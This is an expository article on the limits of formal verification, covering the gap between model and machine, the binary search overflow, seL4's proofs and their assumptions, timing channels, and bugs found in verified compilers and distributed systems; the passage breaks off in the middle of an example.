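# Limits of formal verification when the model may not match the running system

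## What a formal proof says about a running system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system has a stated property, for example that a sorting program always returns a sorted list or that one user of an operating system can never read another user's memory. Testing checks only the inputs that someone tries, while a proof covers every input. Researchers have applied formal verification to microprocessors, operating systems, compilers, cryptographic software and, more recently, neural networks, mostly where failure is expensive. Paulson (2017) gives the example of a division error in Intel's Pentium processor, which forced a 1994 recall that cost the company $475 million.

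A proof has to be about something mathematical, so people prove things about a description of a running computer rather than the physical machine itself. The result applies to the machine only as far as the description fits it.

### From what people want to what the hardware does

A *formal model* is a mathematical description of a system, and people prove theorems about this description. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must do. The *implementation* is the code, together with the compiler, runtime and hardware that execute it. The *environment* is everything outside the system that affects it or is affected by it, such as users, networks, sensors and the weather. *Static verification* means proving, before the system runs, that a property holds for all behaviours the model allows. *Model mismatch* is any difference between the formal model and the running system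 that can make a proved property false in practice.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith uses a milk round to explain the difference between a specification and a program. The specification is "one delivery at each store, by the shortest total route". The program is "drive four blocks north, turn right, stop at the grocery on the corner", and so on. Smith also describes the steps between what people want and what a machine does. The people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, the weapons designers ask for radar monitoring, and a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. Calling that program "correct" leaves open whose intention it satisfies.

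A proof can cover some of the links in such a chain and not others.

| Link | Can a proof cover it? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| What people want → specification | No | The specification permits something nobody wanted |
| Specification → formal model of the program | Yes | The program has a bug |
| Formal model of the program → machine code | Yes, given a mathematical account of the language and the processor's instructions | The model has ideal arithmetic and the machine does not |
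| Processor's instructions → circuit design | Yes, down to logic gates | The circuit computes something else |
| Circuit design → physical chip | No | A manufacturing fault, overheating, a cosmic ray |
| Assumed environment → actual world | No | Something turns up that the designers left out |

### Soundness, completeness, refinement and trust

A verifier is *sound* if it reports "proved" only when the property holds of the model. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds of the model. Both definitions refer only to the model, so the running system can still fail after a sound verifier has correctly proved the property.

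Researchers use *refinement proofs* to connect an abstract description of a system to one closer to code. Let *A* be an abstract description and *C* a more detailed one, and let *B(A)* and *B(C)* be the sets of externally observable behaviours each allows. *C* refines *A* when *B(C)* ⊆ *B(A)*, meaning that *C* allows only behaviours that *A* also allows. Any property shared by every behaviour in *B(A)* therefore holds for every behaviour in *B(C)*. Refinements also compose, so a proof from specification to design and another from design to code together give a proof from specification to code.

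To prove a refinement, the prover usually picks a relation that pairs states of *C* with states of *A* only if they look the same from outside. The prover then shows that every starting state of *C* is paired with a starting state of *A*, and that whenever *C* takes a step from a paired state, *A* can take zero or more steps that restore the pairing. By induction, every run of *C* has a matching run of *A*.

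The *trusted computing base* is everything a proof assumes to be correct without proving it, commonly including the hardware, the compiler and the program that checks the proof. The checker matters a good deal because formal proofs can run to millions of steps and no human reads them. Most people who write such proofs use a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) in which a person supplies the strategy and the machine checks each step. Paulson traces the standard design to Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF system, in which only a small kernel of code can create theorems. Users can build their own automation on top of the kernel, and errors in that automation cannot make the system accept an invalid theorem.

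### Binary search, proved and broken

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by comparing it with the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain it. The program keeps two positions, *low* and *high*, that bound the part still being searched, and in each round it computes the midpoint (*low* + *high*) / 2, rounded down. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986) contains a version that Bentley proved correct and then tested. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported a bug in that version. Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

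The argument for the program depends on the midpoint lying between *low* and *high*. For whole numbers, if *low* ≤ *high*, then 2·*low* ≤ *low* + *high* ≤ 2·*high*, and halving gives *low* ≤ midpoint ≤ *high*.

A Java integer, however, has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. When a sum exceeds that, it wraps around, which amounts to subtracting 2³², or 4,294,967,296. If *low* is 1,500,000,000 and *high* is 2,000,000,000, as can happen when a program searches only the upper part of a very large array, the sum should be 3,500,000,000. The machine instead stores −794,967,296, and half of that is −397,483,648, which is not a position in any array. Java then stops with an error, while in C the results are unpredictable.

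The algebra is correct for a program running on unbounded integers, which no real machine has. On a 32-bit machine, the theorem needs the added premise that *low* + *high* never exceeds 2³¹ − 1. When Bentley wrote, this premise was effectively true because an array of a billion elements was, as Bloch puts it, inconceivable. By 2006 such arrays were common at Google. Treating integers as unbounded had gone from a harmless simplification to a model mismatch that mattered, even though neither the code nor the proof had changed.

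One repair is to compute *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2, which gives 1,750,000,000 in the example and never leaves the range. The fix that Bloch first published for C also rested on a wrong model, this time of the programming language. It added two signed numbers and relied on a particular result when the sum overflowed, but the C standard leaves signed overflow undefined. A reader, Antoine Trux, pointed this out, and Bloch corrected the post in 2008.

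### The argument that a proof never reaches the machine

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had detected its own signals reflected from the rising moon. The officers assessing the threat doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and no counter-attack followed.

Smith argued that there is no reason to think a proof of correctness would have prevented the alarm. The designers' model of the sky included missiles but not the moon. They would have written both the program and the specification in terms of that model, and a proof would have shown that the two agreed. Logic has a well-developed theory of how descriptions relate to a model but no theory of how the model relates to the world, and Smith claimed that systems commonly fail because of inadequacies in this second relationship. He therefore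 wanted computer scientists to stop using the word "correctness" and speak of "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions. He added that simulation has the same problem, because people build simulations from the same model.

His factoring example shows the gap between what someone wants a program to do and what the specification requires. The specification asks for a program that, given a number *C*, produces *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. Someone writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and runs it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14. The proof is correct, but the specification carelessly allows 1 as a factor. Even if it is changed to exclude 1, a program that returns −1 and −14 would meet it.

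The philosopher James Fetzer put the case more strongly in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that algorithms are logical structures that people can reason about deductively, but a program running on a computer is a causal system, whose behavior we can know only from experience and therefore with uncertainty. He concluded that a completely reliable general method for guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

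Avra Cohn came to a similar view of the limits from inside a verification project, though she did not endorse Fetzer's conclusion. The project concerned Viper, a microprocessor that the British defence ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed for uses such as aviation and the control of nuclear plants. The designers intended from the outset to have a formal proof and kept the chip simple for that purpose. They described it at several levels:

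- a top-level specification, which gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and the visible registers;
- a "major state" model, which splits each instruction into a sequence of events;
- a "block model", with units such as the arithmetic-logic unit, the part that does the sums;
- the circuit design, down to individual gates.

Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, described the limits of her proofs. She proved that the major state model fits the top-level specification, but both used the same symbol for the arithmetic-logic unit. The proof did not depend on how the unit worked, so it would not have detected a mistake in the arithmetic. For the block model, she derived the effect of every instruction in several million elementary inference steps, but for practical reasons she did not finish the comparison with the top level. She also had to assume that nobody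 resets the chip in the middle of an instruction and that its time-out never fires. The top-level specification covers neither event, so no proof against it could show that the chip handles them properly. Promotional material nonetheless advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to it", where "it" is the formal specification.

The proof work found minor errors in the top-level specification and the major state model, but as far as anyone could tell, the manufactured chips did not have them. Cohn thought this was probably because the manufacturers had worked from different design documents. By the same reasoning, a chip could contain mistakes that were absent from the verified description. At the block level, the designers had supplied part of the model as a diagram, and Cohn swapped the names of two lines when she first transcribed it. She deduced plausible-looking results from the faulty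 version for some time before an unsystematic inspection revealed the mistake.

She concluded that one cannot prove anything about a chip or an intention. Verification relates a model of the chip to a model of the intention, and proof cannot establish how well either model matches what it represents.

Modeling the next layer down removes a real source of error but leaves an assumption about the layer below. The binary search proof assumed ideal integers. A new proof for 32-bit integers removes that assumption but still assumes that the compiler translates the arithmetic faithfully. A proof of the compiler assumes that the processor follows its manual, and a proof of the processor down to its gates assumes that silicon behaves like a Boolean function. Even for seL4, an operating-system kernel with proofs that reach the machine code on some processors, the project's *What the Proofs Assume*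 states that some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

### The reply from applied mathematics

Ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart et al., 1989), a letter to the journal that had published it. Their main substantive objection was that he had attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field claimed that a proof absolutely guarantees how a program will execute on hardware. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had claimed exactly that. Hoare had written in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be found from its text by deduction alone.

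In a column for mathematicians, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise (1989) agreed with Fetzer that there is a gap between model and machine, but denied that it is special to computers. The same gap exists whenever mathematics is applied to the physical world. An astronomer can predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to have proved where the satellite will be. Barwise called the mistake of taking a mathematical model for the thing it models the Fallacy of Identification. A reader of the column, Richard Dudley, noticed that the Hoare quotation was missing a phrase. The original refers to the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment". Barwise answered that restoring the phrase did not remove the ambiguity, because "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. If it means the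 physical surroundings, Fetzer is right and the proof is impossible, but if it means the model, the proof is possible and its usefulness depends on how well the model fits the machine.

That seems to settle the philosophical part of the dispute. In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) gives a purely logical objection to the claim that verification is impossible. If a specification is trivially true, every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim as stated but hardly addresses Fetzer's concern, which was about nontrivial specifications.

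According to Barwise, models of programs and processors are better than average for applied mathematics, because people built these things and know how they work. Models of the surroundings are much worse, especially when the surroundings include users with beliefs, habits and limited skill with a mouse. He therefore distinguished *program correctness*, which means that the machine carries out the intended algorithm, from *computer system correctness*, which means that the algorithm does the intended job in the world. The binary search error was a failure of program correctness, and the Thule station error was a failure of computer system correctness.

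A formal proof shows that if assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ hold, so does the property. If the running system violates the property, then at least one of the assumptions is false, barring an error in the proof checker, and the engineers can check a finite list of assumptions instead of the whole code base. This works only if the list is complete. Bentley's argument, for example, relied on the premise about the size of the sum, but nobody had written it down.

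Some researchers have tried to state the value of a proof in terms that an engineer assessing risk could use. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) adopted Bev Littlewood's idea of the probability that a piece of software is perfect. A formal proof is then evidence that raises this probability, and an assessor weighs it against the ways in which verification itself can go wrong. Cohn offered what she called a guess from outside the field of reliability, that the correctness of an abstract design was still a relatively minor contribution to the reliability of a real system. She made this guess when her own proof did not reach the gate level.

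### Why verification stays partial

Even if more detail closes the gap between the model and the running system, Rice's theorem is part of the reason not to model everything. The theorem covers any property that depends on what a program computes rather than how its text looks, and that some programs have and others lack. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

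Suppose, for example, that a tool could always tell whether a program returns 0 on every input. For any program *Q* and input *x*, we could write a program *R* that ignores its own input, runs *Q* on *x*, and then returns 0. *R* returns 0 on every input if *Q* stops on *x*, and never returns anything if *Q* runs forever. Checking *R* with the tool would therefore tell us whether *Q* stops, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for all programs.

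Rice's theorem rules out a tool that is fully automatic, always finishes and is always right for programs in general, but people can still prove things about a particular program. They have to give up at least one of those three properties, and large projects usually give up full automation. Paulson points out that more automation requires a less expressive logic. A computer can in principle settle every question in Boolean logic, which has only "and", "or" and "not". If the logic also has the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" over individual objects, a machine could find a proof of every valid statement, but there is no way to tell beforehand how long the search will take or whether the statement is false. Once integer arithmetic is added, which even simple specifications need, no automatic procedure can decide every question, so people have to guide the proofs by hand.

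A real computer has finite memory, so one could in principle examine all its states, but there can be too many to do this in practice. A system of 20 components with 10 states each has 10²⁰ combined states. A *model checker*, a program that explores the reachable states of a model in search of one that breaks a property, would need over 3,000 years to visit them all at a billion per second, and over 30,000 years if the system had one more component. This growth is called *state explosion*. Even two 32-bit variables have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ joint values, which would take some 585 years to visit at the same speed. Good model checkers handle many states together and skip those that symmetry makes redundant, which helps enormously on some systems and hardly at all on others. Neural networks are also hard to verify. Even for a common, simple type, the problem is NP-complete, so every known method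 can take exponential time in the worst case.

Smith estimated in 1985 that proofs could handle programs of several hundred lines, while the planned American missile defence system would need ten million. Proofs can now cover much larger programs, but systems have also grown much larger. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (Rahman, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for checking the security of modern chips, describes formal verification as exhaustive within its scope and most effective on well-defined subsystems. The survey finds that it is rarely sufficient alone for a whole chip with its firmware and software, and lists state explosion, the effort of abstraction and the difficulty of modelling the chip's surroundings as obstacles.

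Engineers who cannot afford the full proof have three ways out. They can simplify the model, bound the search, or leave parts unproved. Binary search shows what each of them costs, because each can miss the same bug:

- *Simplify the model.* Treat the integers as unbounded. The midpoint step shrinks to one line of algebra, and the overflow disappears from view.
- *Bound the search.* Keep 32-bit arithmetic but check only arrays of up to 1,000 elements. Every case passes, since the trouble starts at about a billion.
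- *Leave parts unproved.* Take it as given that the midpoint lies between *low* and *high*, and prove everything else with care. The one false statement is now the one that nobody checked.

Setting a bound, leaving statements unproved and simplifying the model all produce *partial coverage*, in which only some parts, properties or sizes of a system have a proof. Simplification is the hardest of the three to notice afterwards. A bound is stated as a number, and a tool can list unproved statements. With a simplified model, the proof is complete but applies to something slightly different from the system, so the simplification saves work but introduces model mismatch.

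How much a mismatch matters depends on which details the model omits. Suppose an engineer shrinks the integers to 8 bits, so that the largest value is 127, and checks arrays of up to 100 elements. This model is far smaller than the real machine and in one sense less realistic than ideal arithmetic, yet it catches the bug. With *low* = 60 and *high* = 99, the sum is 159, which wraps to −97. The model catches this because it keeps the one feature that matters here, a maximum integer value. Paulson similarly advises that a model may treat encryption as unbreakable, because attackers defeat many systems without breaking the encryption, but must include the aspects of the implementation that people worry about most.

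The details people worry about tend to be hard to verify. Cohn called the proof for Viper's major state model, which left out the arithmetic, lengthy but straightforward. She could not finish the proof for the block model, which included the arithmetic. She thought unsuspected errors were especially likely at the levels below that, in gate layout, electrical effects and timing, but researchers did not yet have models of these that were good enough to be worth verifying.

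## The seL4 microkernel: a proof that reaches the machine code

An operating system's kernel runs with full control of the processor and memory. In a conventional system such as Linux, the kernel includes device drivers, file systems and network code, tens of millions of lines in all, and a mistake in any of it can expose everything on the machine. A *microkernel* does only the jobs that need full control. It divides memory among programs, decides which one runs next, passes messages between them and checks their permissions. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs, so an attacker who exploits a bug in a network driver gains control of the driver but not the whole computer, if the microkernel works correctly.

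seL4 is a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of verified C code. It is probably the strongest case for formal verification of a large piece of system software, because its developers proved that the code does what its specification requires, and not merely that it avoids certain common errors. They completed this proof on 29 July 2009, when, as the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* recounts, they removed the last "sorry". Users of the proof assistant Isabelle write "sorry" where a proof is missing, and Isabelle then accepts the statement unchecked. Such a statement is an *admitted proof*.

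### From the specification to the binary

The seL4 proofs connect four descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one before. They differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which chooses the next thread (a running sequence of instructions) to get the processor.

The *abstract specification* states what each request to the kernel does, but not how the kernel does it. The original version required only that the scheduler pick some thread that is ready to run, or else idle.

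The *executable specification* adds the data structures and algorithms, such as a queue of waiting threads for each priority level. Proving that it refines the abstract specification rules out design errors, such as a queue that loses a thread. The team needed *invariants* for this proof, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel call. One invariant is that every reference inside the kernel points to an object of the right type.

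In the C code, the queues become linked records in memory and the numbers become fixed-size machine words. The refinement proof for this step rules out null-pointer errors, buffer overflows, memory leaks and operations that the C language leaves undefined. An overflow like the one in Bentley's binary search would block the proof, because integers in the model have a maximum value.

The last description is the *binary*, the machine code that the processor executes. The team checked the compiler's output rather than verifying the compiler itself. A tool translates that output back into mathematical functions, using a model of the processor's instructions, and automatic solvers compare each function with its C original. This rules out compiler bugs in the kernel and differences between how the compiler and the provers interpret C. The seL4 project acknowledges that two of the solvers, Z3 and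 SONOLAR, offer less assurance than Isabelle.

Nobody can leave a C function out of this chain by accident, because the proof fails if anything is missing. A developer explains in the forum thread *Which code is verified?* that every function in the processed source file has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or is never called.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Code can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification lets one program overwrite another. The team therefore proved security theorems about the specification and showed that they also hold for the code.

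The integrity theorem starts from a policy that lists what each component may change. If the kernel acts for component *X* and the system moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the two states can differ only in what the policy allows *X* to change.

The confidentiality theorem compares two runs. Let *s* ~ *t* mean that states *s* and *t* agree on everything component *B* can observe. Suppose the policy forbids any flow of information from *A* to *B*, and the two runs start in states that satisfy *s* ~ *t* and differ only in *A*'s secrets. Then the relation still holds after every step, so nothing *B* can observe depends on *A*'s secrets.

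Refinement alone does not preserve this property. Suppose a specification allows a call to return either 0 or 1, and the code returns *A*'s secret bit. The specification allows each individual run, so the code refines it, but the code still leaks the secret. The seL4 team had to remove such choices from the specification wherever a program could observe the result, including the scheduler's freedom to pick any thread.

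Both theorems also depend on the system's configuration. Integrity fails between two components if the designer gives one write access to the other. Confidentiality holds only between *domains*, groups of threads that take turns on the processor for fixed periods. Without fixed periods, *B* could infer what *A* was doing from how soon its own turn came. Until 2026, developers had to compile a single, permanent schedule into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, then implemented and verified a version that can change schedules, so that a system can have longer turns while it starts up.

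### Size and cost

The project's original paper, *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which roughly 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

That was for functional correctness down to C on one processor architecture. The survey *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) gives 31.2 person-years for verifying seL4's functional correctness and security together, or about three per thousand lines of code. It gives over 50 person-years for the 250,000 lines of the British air traffic control system iFACTS, roughly a fifteenth as much per line, though for a different mix of properties. *The seL4 Verification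 Journey* (Andronick, 2022) counts more than a million lines of seL4 proof, about a hundred for each line of the kernel, but the total includes proofs for several architectures.

Few systems have proofs this deep because the proofs take so much work, though the amount of work may be falling. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

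### What the proofs assume

The project publishes its assumptions and its reasons for accepting them. The right-hand column below gives an example of what could go wrong if each assumption were false.

| Assumption | If it were false |
|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly is correct. On Arm this is about 340 lines, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware. | The kernel could restore the wrong register contents, and one program would continue with another's data. |
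| The hardware works as the model predicts, within its operating conditions and without tampering. | A flipped bit in the memory permissions could let a program write to the kernel. |
| The code that manages the caches and the TLB (the processor's store of recent address translations) is correct and does not affect the kernel's behaviour. | A program could use an outdated translation to write to memory that now belongs to another program. |
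| The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a consistent state. | The invariants might not hold at the start, so the proof by induction would not apply to that run. |
| No device with direct memory access (DMA), such as a network card, misbehaves. | A card with a wrong address could overwrite the kernel without passing any of its permission checks. |
| The team has identified every condition under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. | The kernel could read or write a different location from the one in the model. |
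| The model includes every channel through which information can flow. Only the confidentiality proof needs this. | Secrets could leak through a channel that the model omits. |

The team also assumes that its logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but considers errors in the listed assumptions much more likely.

DMA probably creates the most work for someone building a real product. The kernel can prevent an ordinary driver from touching other programs' memory, but a driver that controls a DMA device can make the device write there. The project says that developers must verify such drivers too for the proof to apply. Many processors have a hardware unit that restricts which memory devices can access, but none of the verified configurations models it.

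The project expects that researchers could in principle eliminate these assumptions. It verified an earlier version of the boot code down to an executable specification, and other groups have verified assembly and low-level hardware management. Combining these proofs in a single framework is harder. For example, if the model includes the TLB, even reading from memory can change the machine's state, because the processor may store a new address translation. Every proof about a memory access must then account for that change.

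### Secrets that leak through time

The project acknowledges in its list that the last assumption in the table is false: "We know this not to be the case." The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which has no clock.

A *timing channel* exists when the timing of events that someone can observe depends on a secret. Suppose *A* and *B* take turns on one processor and share its cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data:

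1. *B* fills the cache with its own data.
2. *A* runs. If its secret bit is 1, it reads an address that displaces some of *B*'s data. If the bit is 0, it reads an address elsewhere that does not.
3. *B* reads its data again and measures how long this takes. Data still in the cache arrives within a few processor cycles, while data from main memory may take a couple of hundred.

*B* can infer from a slow read that the bit is 1. But *B* reads the same values whether the bit is 0 or 1, so the two runs still satisfy *s* ~ *t* in the model, and the proof is correct even though *B* has the secret.

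Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack disclosed in January 2018, rely on this kind of measurement. A modern processor predicts which instructions it will need and executes them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but data those instructions loaded into the cache stays there. In Meltdown, the attacker's program reads a forbidden kernel address. On affected processors, the next few instructions can use the value before the permission check stops them, and they load a cache entry whose position depends on that value. The attacker then finds the entry by timing memory accesses. In Spectre, the attacker manipulates the processor's predictions so that the victim's own code briefly runs past a safety check and leaves a similar trace.

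A processor vulnerable to Meltdown can match the seL4 hardware model in every register and memory value and still leak data, because the model has no clock. This omission does not affect integrity or functional correctness, since these attacks read data without changing it.

In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) argued that operating systems should prevent leaks through timing as they already prevent direct access to memory. The design gives each domain memory that maps to a separate part of the large shared caches, so that one domain cannot displace another's data. The system clears smaller caches and other state that it cannot divide whenever the processor switches domains, and makes each switch last a fixed time so that the time spent clearing reveals nothing. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel, because a shared copy would leave traces in the cache. Ge implemented this in an experimental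 version of seL4 and measured its effectiveness and its effect on performance on Arm and x86 processors.

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) proposes a way to prove that this works without a model of exactly how long everything takes, which manufacturers do not publish and which changes with each chip. Let the duration of a step be *f*(*h*), where *h* is the hidden hardware state that can affect it and *f* is an unknown but fixed function. If dividing and clearing the hardware ensure that *h* is the same whatever *A*'s secret is, then *f*(*h*) is also the same, whatever *f* is. The argument requires hardware that lets the operating system divide or clear every piece of shared state that affects timing. This premise is false for any chip with a hidden store of such state that software can neither divide nor clear.

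*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formalised time protection and the hardware mechanisms it needs, in a way designed to connect with seL4's existing confidentiality proofs. Those proofs use the fixed-turn domain scheduler, whereas Ge's prototype switched between copies of the kernel, so the proofs did not apply directly to the prototype. The theorem about seL4's own code still does not cover time. In June 2026, Sison was still presenting work on the obstacles to proving time protection for seL4, in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*.

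### Which versions of seL4 have which proofs

seL4's proofs apply to particular configurations, meaning combinations of processor, features and settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with Proofcraft's announcements up to August 2026. "No" means neither source lists a completed proof.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary |
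|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast path | Yes | Sources differ |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality version | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the fast path | No | No |
| Several cores sharing one kernel | No | No | No |

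The *fast path* is code optimised for the most common messages between programs. The mixed-criticality version has a new scheduler for systems such as cars, where urgent and less important tasks share a processor. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, reports a proof of correct compilation for ordinary 64-bit RISC-V, but the Foundation's configuration list does not include one. That list gives the whole chain, from the security theorems to the binary, for only one configuration, a 32-bit Arm board with floating-point support turned off.

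Coverage has nevertheless widened. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), every Arm platform seL4 supports now has a verified configuration, though often with fewer theorems proved than for that board.

Multicore processors are the largest gap, since most computers now have them. In the slides for *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, Lewis (2024) added a footnote to the project's claim to be the world's most highly assured kernel: "only when running on a single core". The existing proofs assume that each kernel call runs from start to finish without interference. When several cores share one kernel, one core can change a data structure while another is halfway through a call, and the proof would have to cover every way their steps can interleave. Proofcraft is instead verifying a *multikernel*, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each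 core, so much of the sequential reasoning should carry over. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules this project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

### Where the faults have been

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the team finished the integrity proofs. This is the project's own count. The project also reports finding small defects in every class of unverified code, including boot code and code that depends on assumptions about the hardware or the compiler.

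Some of the faults in unverified configurations were serious. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer error that could crash Arm systems running virtual machines on several cores. Version 14 fixed a bookkeeping error in x86 virtual machine support that had been present since version 4 and could also crash the whole system. The most severe fault reported in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) allowed a malicious virtual machine on x86, with help from the program managing it, to run its own code with full kernel privileges.

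Version 16 also fixed a critical fault that did affect verified configurations. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough permissions could map a block of memory and then remove the page table that the processor used to reach it. The program still held a token that recorded the block's old mapping. If it used this token to request cache maintenance, the kernel ran the operation on the old address without checking whether it was still mapped. The processor then raised a fault inside the kernel, which crashed the system.

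The functional correctness theorem implies that the kernel never crashes, but it assumes that cache operations have no effect on the kernel's behaviour. According to the project's list of assumptions, this holds if the kernel uses the operations correctly. The kernel used them incorrectly, and the bug was present in every earlier version. In practice fewer systems were exposed than that suggests, because the two standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give their components the permissions needed to trigger the bug. A second, less severe bug let one thread overwrite another's value in a processor register, because the kernel did not save and restore the register when switching threads. It also affected verified Arm configurations, since the proofs assume that this switching is correct.

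Extending the proofs has exposed further problems. While working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm, Ryan Barry found that the kernel could undo a change to a virtual machine's timer settings, and Alison Felizzi found the same fault independently. Proofcraft had already finished the functional correctness proof for that architecture. Such a proof can miss a fault like this if the specification contains the same mistake or if the fault is in code the proof assumes to be correct. The release notes do not record which was the case here.

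For version 17, later in 2026, the developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations, and also fixed problems in unverified configurations. The Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the issues.

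## Testing software that had been proved correct

The seL4 project counts its own faults, while outsiders have looked for bugs in other verified systems using random inputs, code review or a second verification tool. Where they find a fault matters at least as much as how many they find. A fault in proven code points to a false assumption or an error in the proof, while a fault in the ordinary code around it shows only that the proof did not cover that code.

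### Random programs and a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof written in Rocq. The proof establishes refinement for every source program, meaning that any machine code CompCert produces does only what the source program allows.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith avoids operations whose results the C language leaves undefined, so each program should give the same output whichever compiler translates it. The testers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so the testers didn't need to know the correct output beforehand.

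Over three years, researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. According to *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), they tested 11 compilers, and 11 of the bugs were in CompCert.

The first wrong-code bug in CompCert appeared when it compiled a function that returns `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. The compiled function returned 0, the answer for an unsigned comparison, in which −1 becomes 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the source program and works out the types, and the proof started after that stage. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof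 to cover these type conversions.

Two other bugs involved the model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field for an offset, which cannot go below −32,768, but CompCert's model of the instruction had no such limit. For a function with a lot of local data, the compiler produced an offset of −44,432. The proof did not rule this out because it relied on that model. The assembler, which turns instructions into bits, rejected the result, so nobody got a wrong program.

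Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle end, where compilers optimise code, of all the other compilers but not of CompCert. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes them calling this the striking thing about their results. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error, after about six years of processor time spent trying.

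This is good evidence for the proof, because the same generator found bugs in the optimisers of every other compiler tested. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because CompCert performs fewer optimisations than compilers such as GCC and so has fewer places for bugs to occur.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several machines that have to stay consistent even when messages are lost or machines crash. Fonseca and colleagues examined three such systems that had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi each run copies of a service on several servers and use a protocol that makes every copy process requests in the same order. Chapar is a database of names and values that guarantees *causal consistency*, which means that a client that sees the effect of an earlier change can also see that change.

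Verified code cannot send a packet or write to a disk on its own. Developers connect it to the operating system with a thin layer of ordinary code, the *shim layer*, which is part of the trusted computing base.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the three systems and found 16 faults. They read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and built a tool that duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes, and returns spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems.

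| Place | Number | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, messages | 5 | Verdi crashes if a request arrives in pieces. A client can smuggle extra commands into a Verdi request. Chapar applies duplicated updates twice, never resends lost ones, and can join the remains of an oversized message to the next one. |
| Shim layer, disk | 3 | Verdi cannot restart from a half-written log, loses data if it crashes while saving a snapshot, and ignores an existing snapshot if it fails to open it. |
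| Shim layer, resource limits | 3 | Verdi fails in three ways when a server that has fallen far behind tries to catch up. |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification does not require a server to execute a repeated request only once. A check in a Chapar client program is always true. |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepts any program if the prover crashes. The verifier reports success if the user interrupts it. The package contains incompatible libraries that crash the prover. |

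The total of 16 matches the paper's abstract, although the paper's section on tools mentions four faults and describes only three. IronFleet's developers dispute one of the 16. They already knew that their specification did not cover repeated requests, and did not consider this a bug.

The duplicated update in Chapar shows how a correct theorem can fail to protect a user. Three clients, *A*, *B* and *C*, use different servers:

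1. *A* sets `key` to "NA".
2. *A* sets `key` to "Request".
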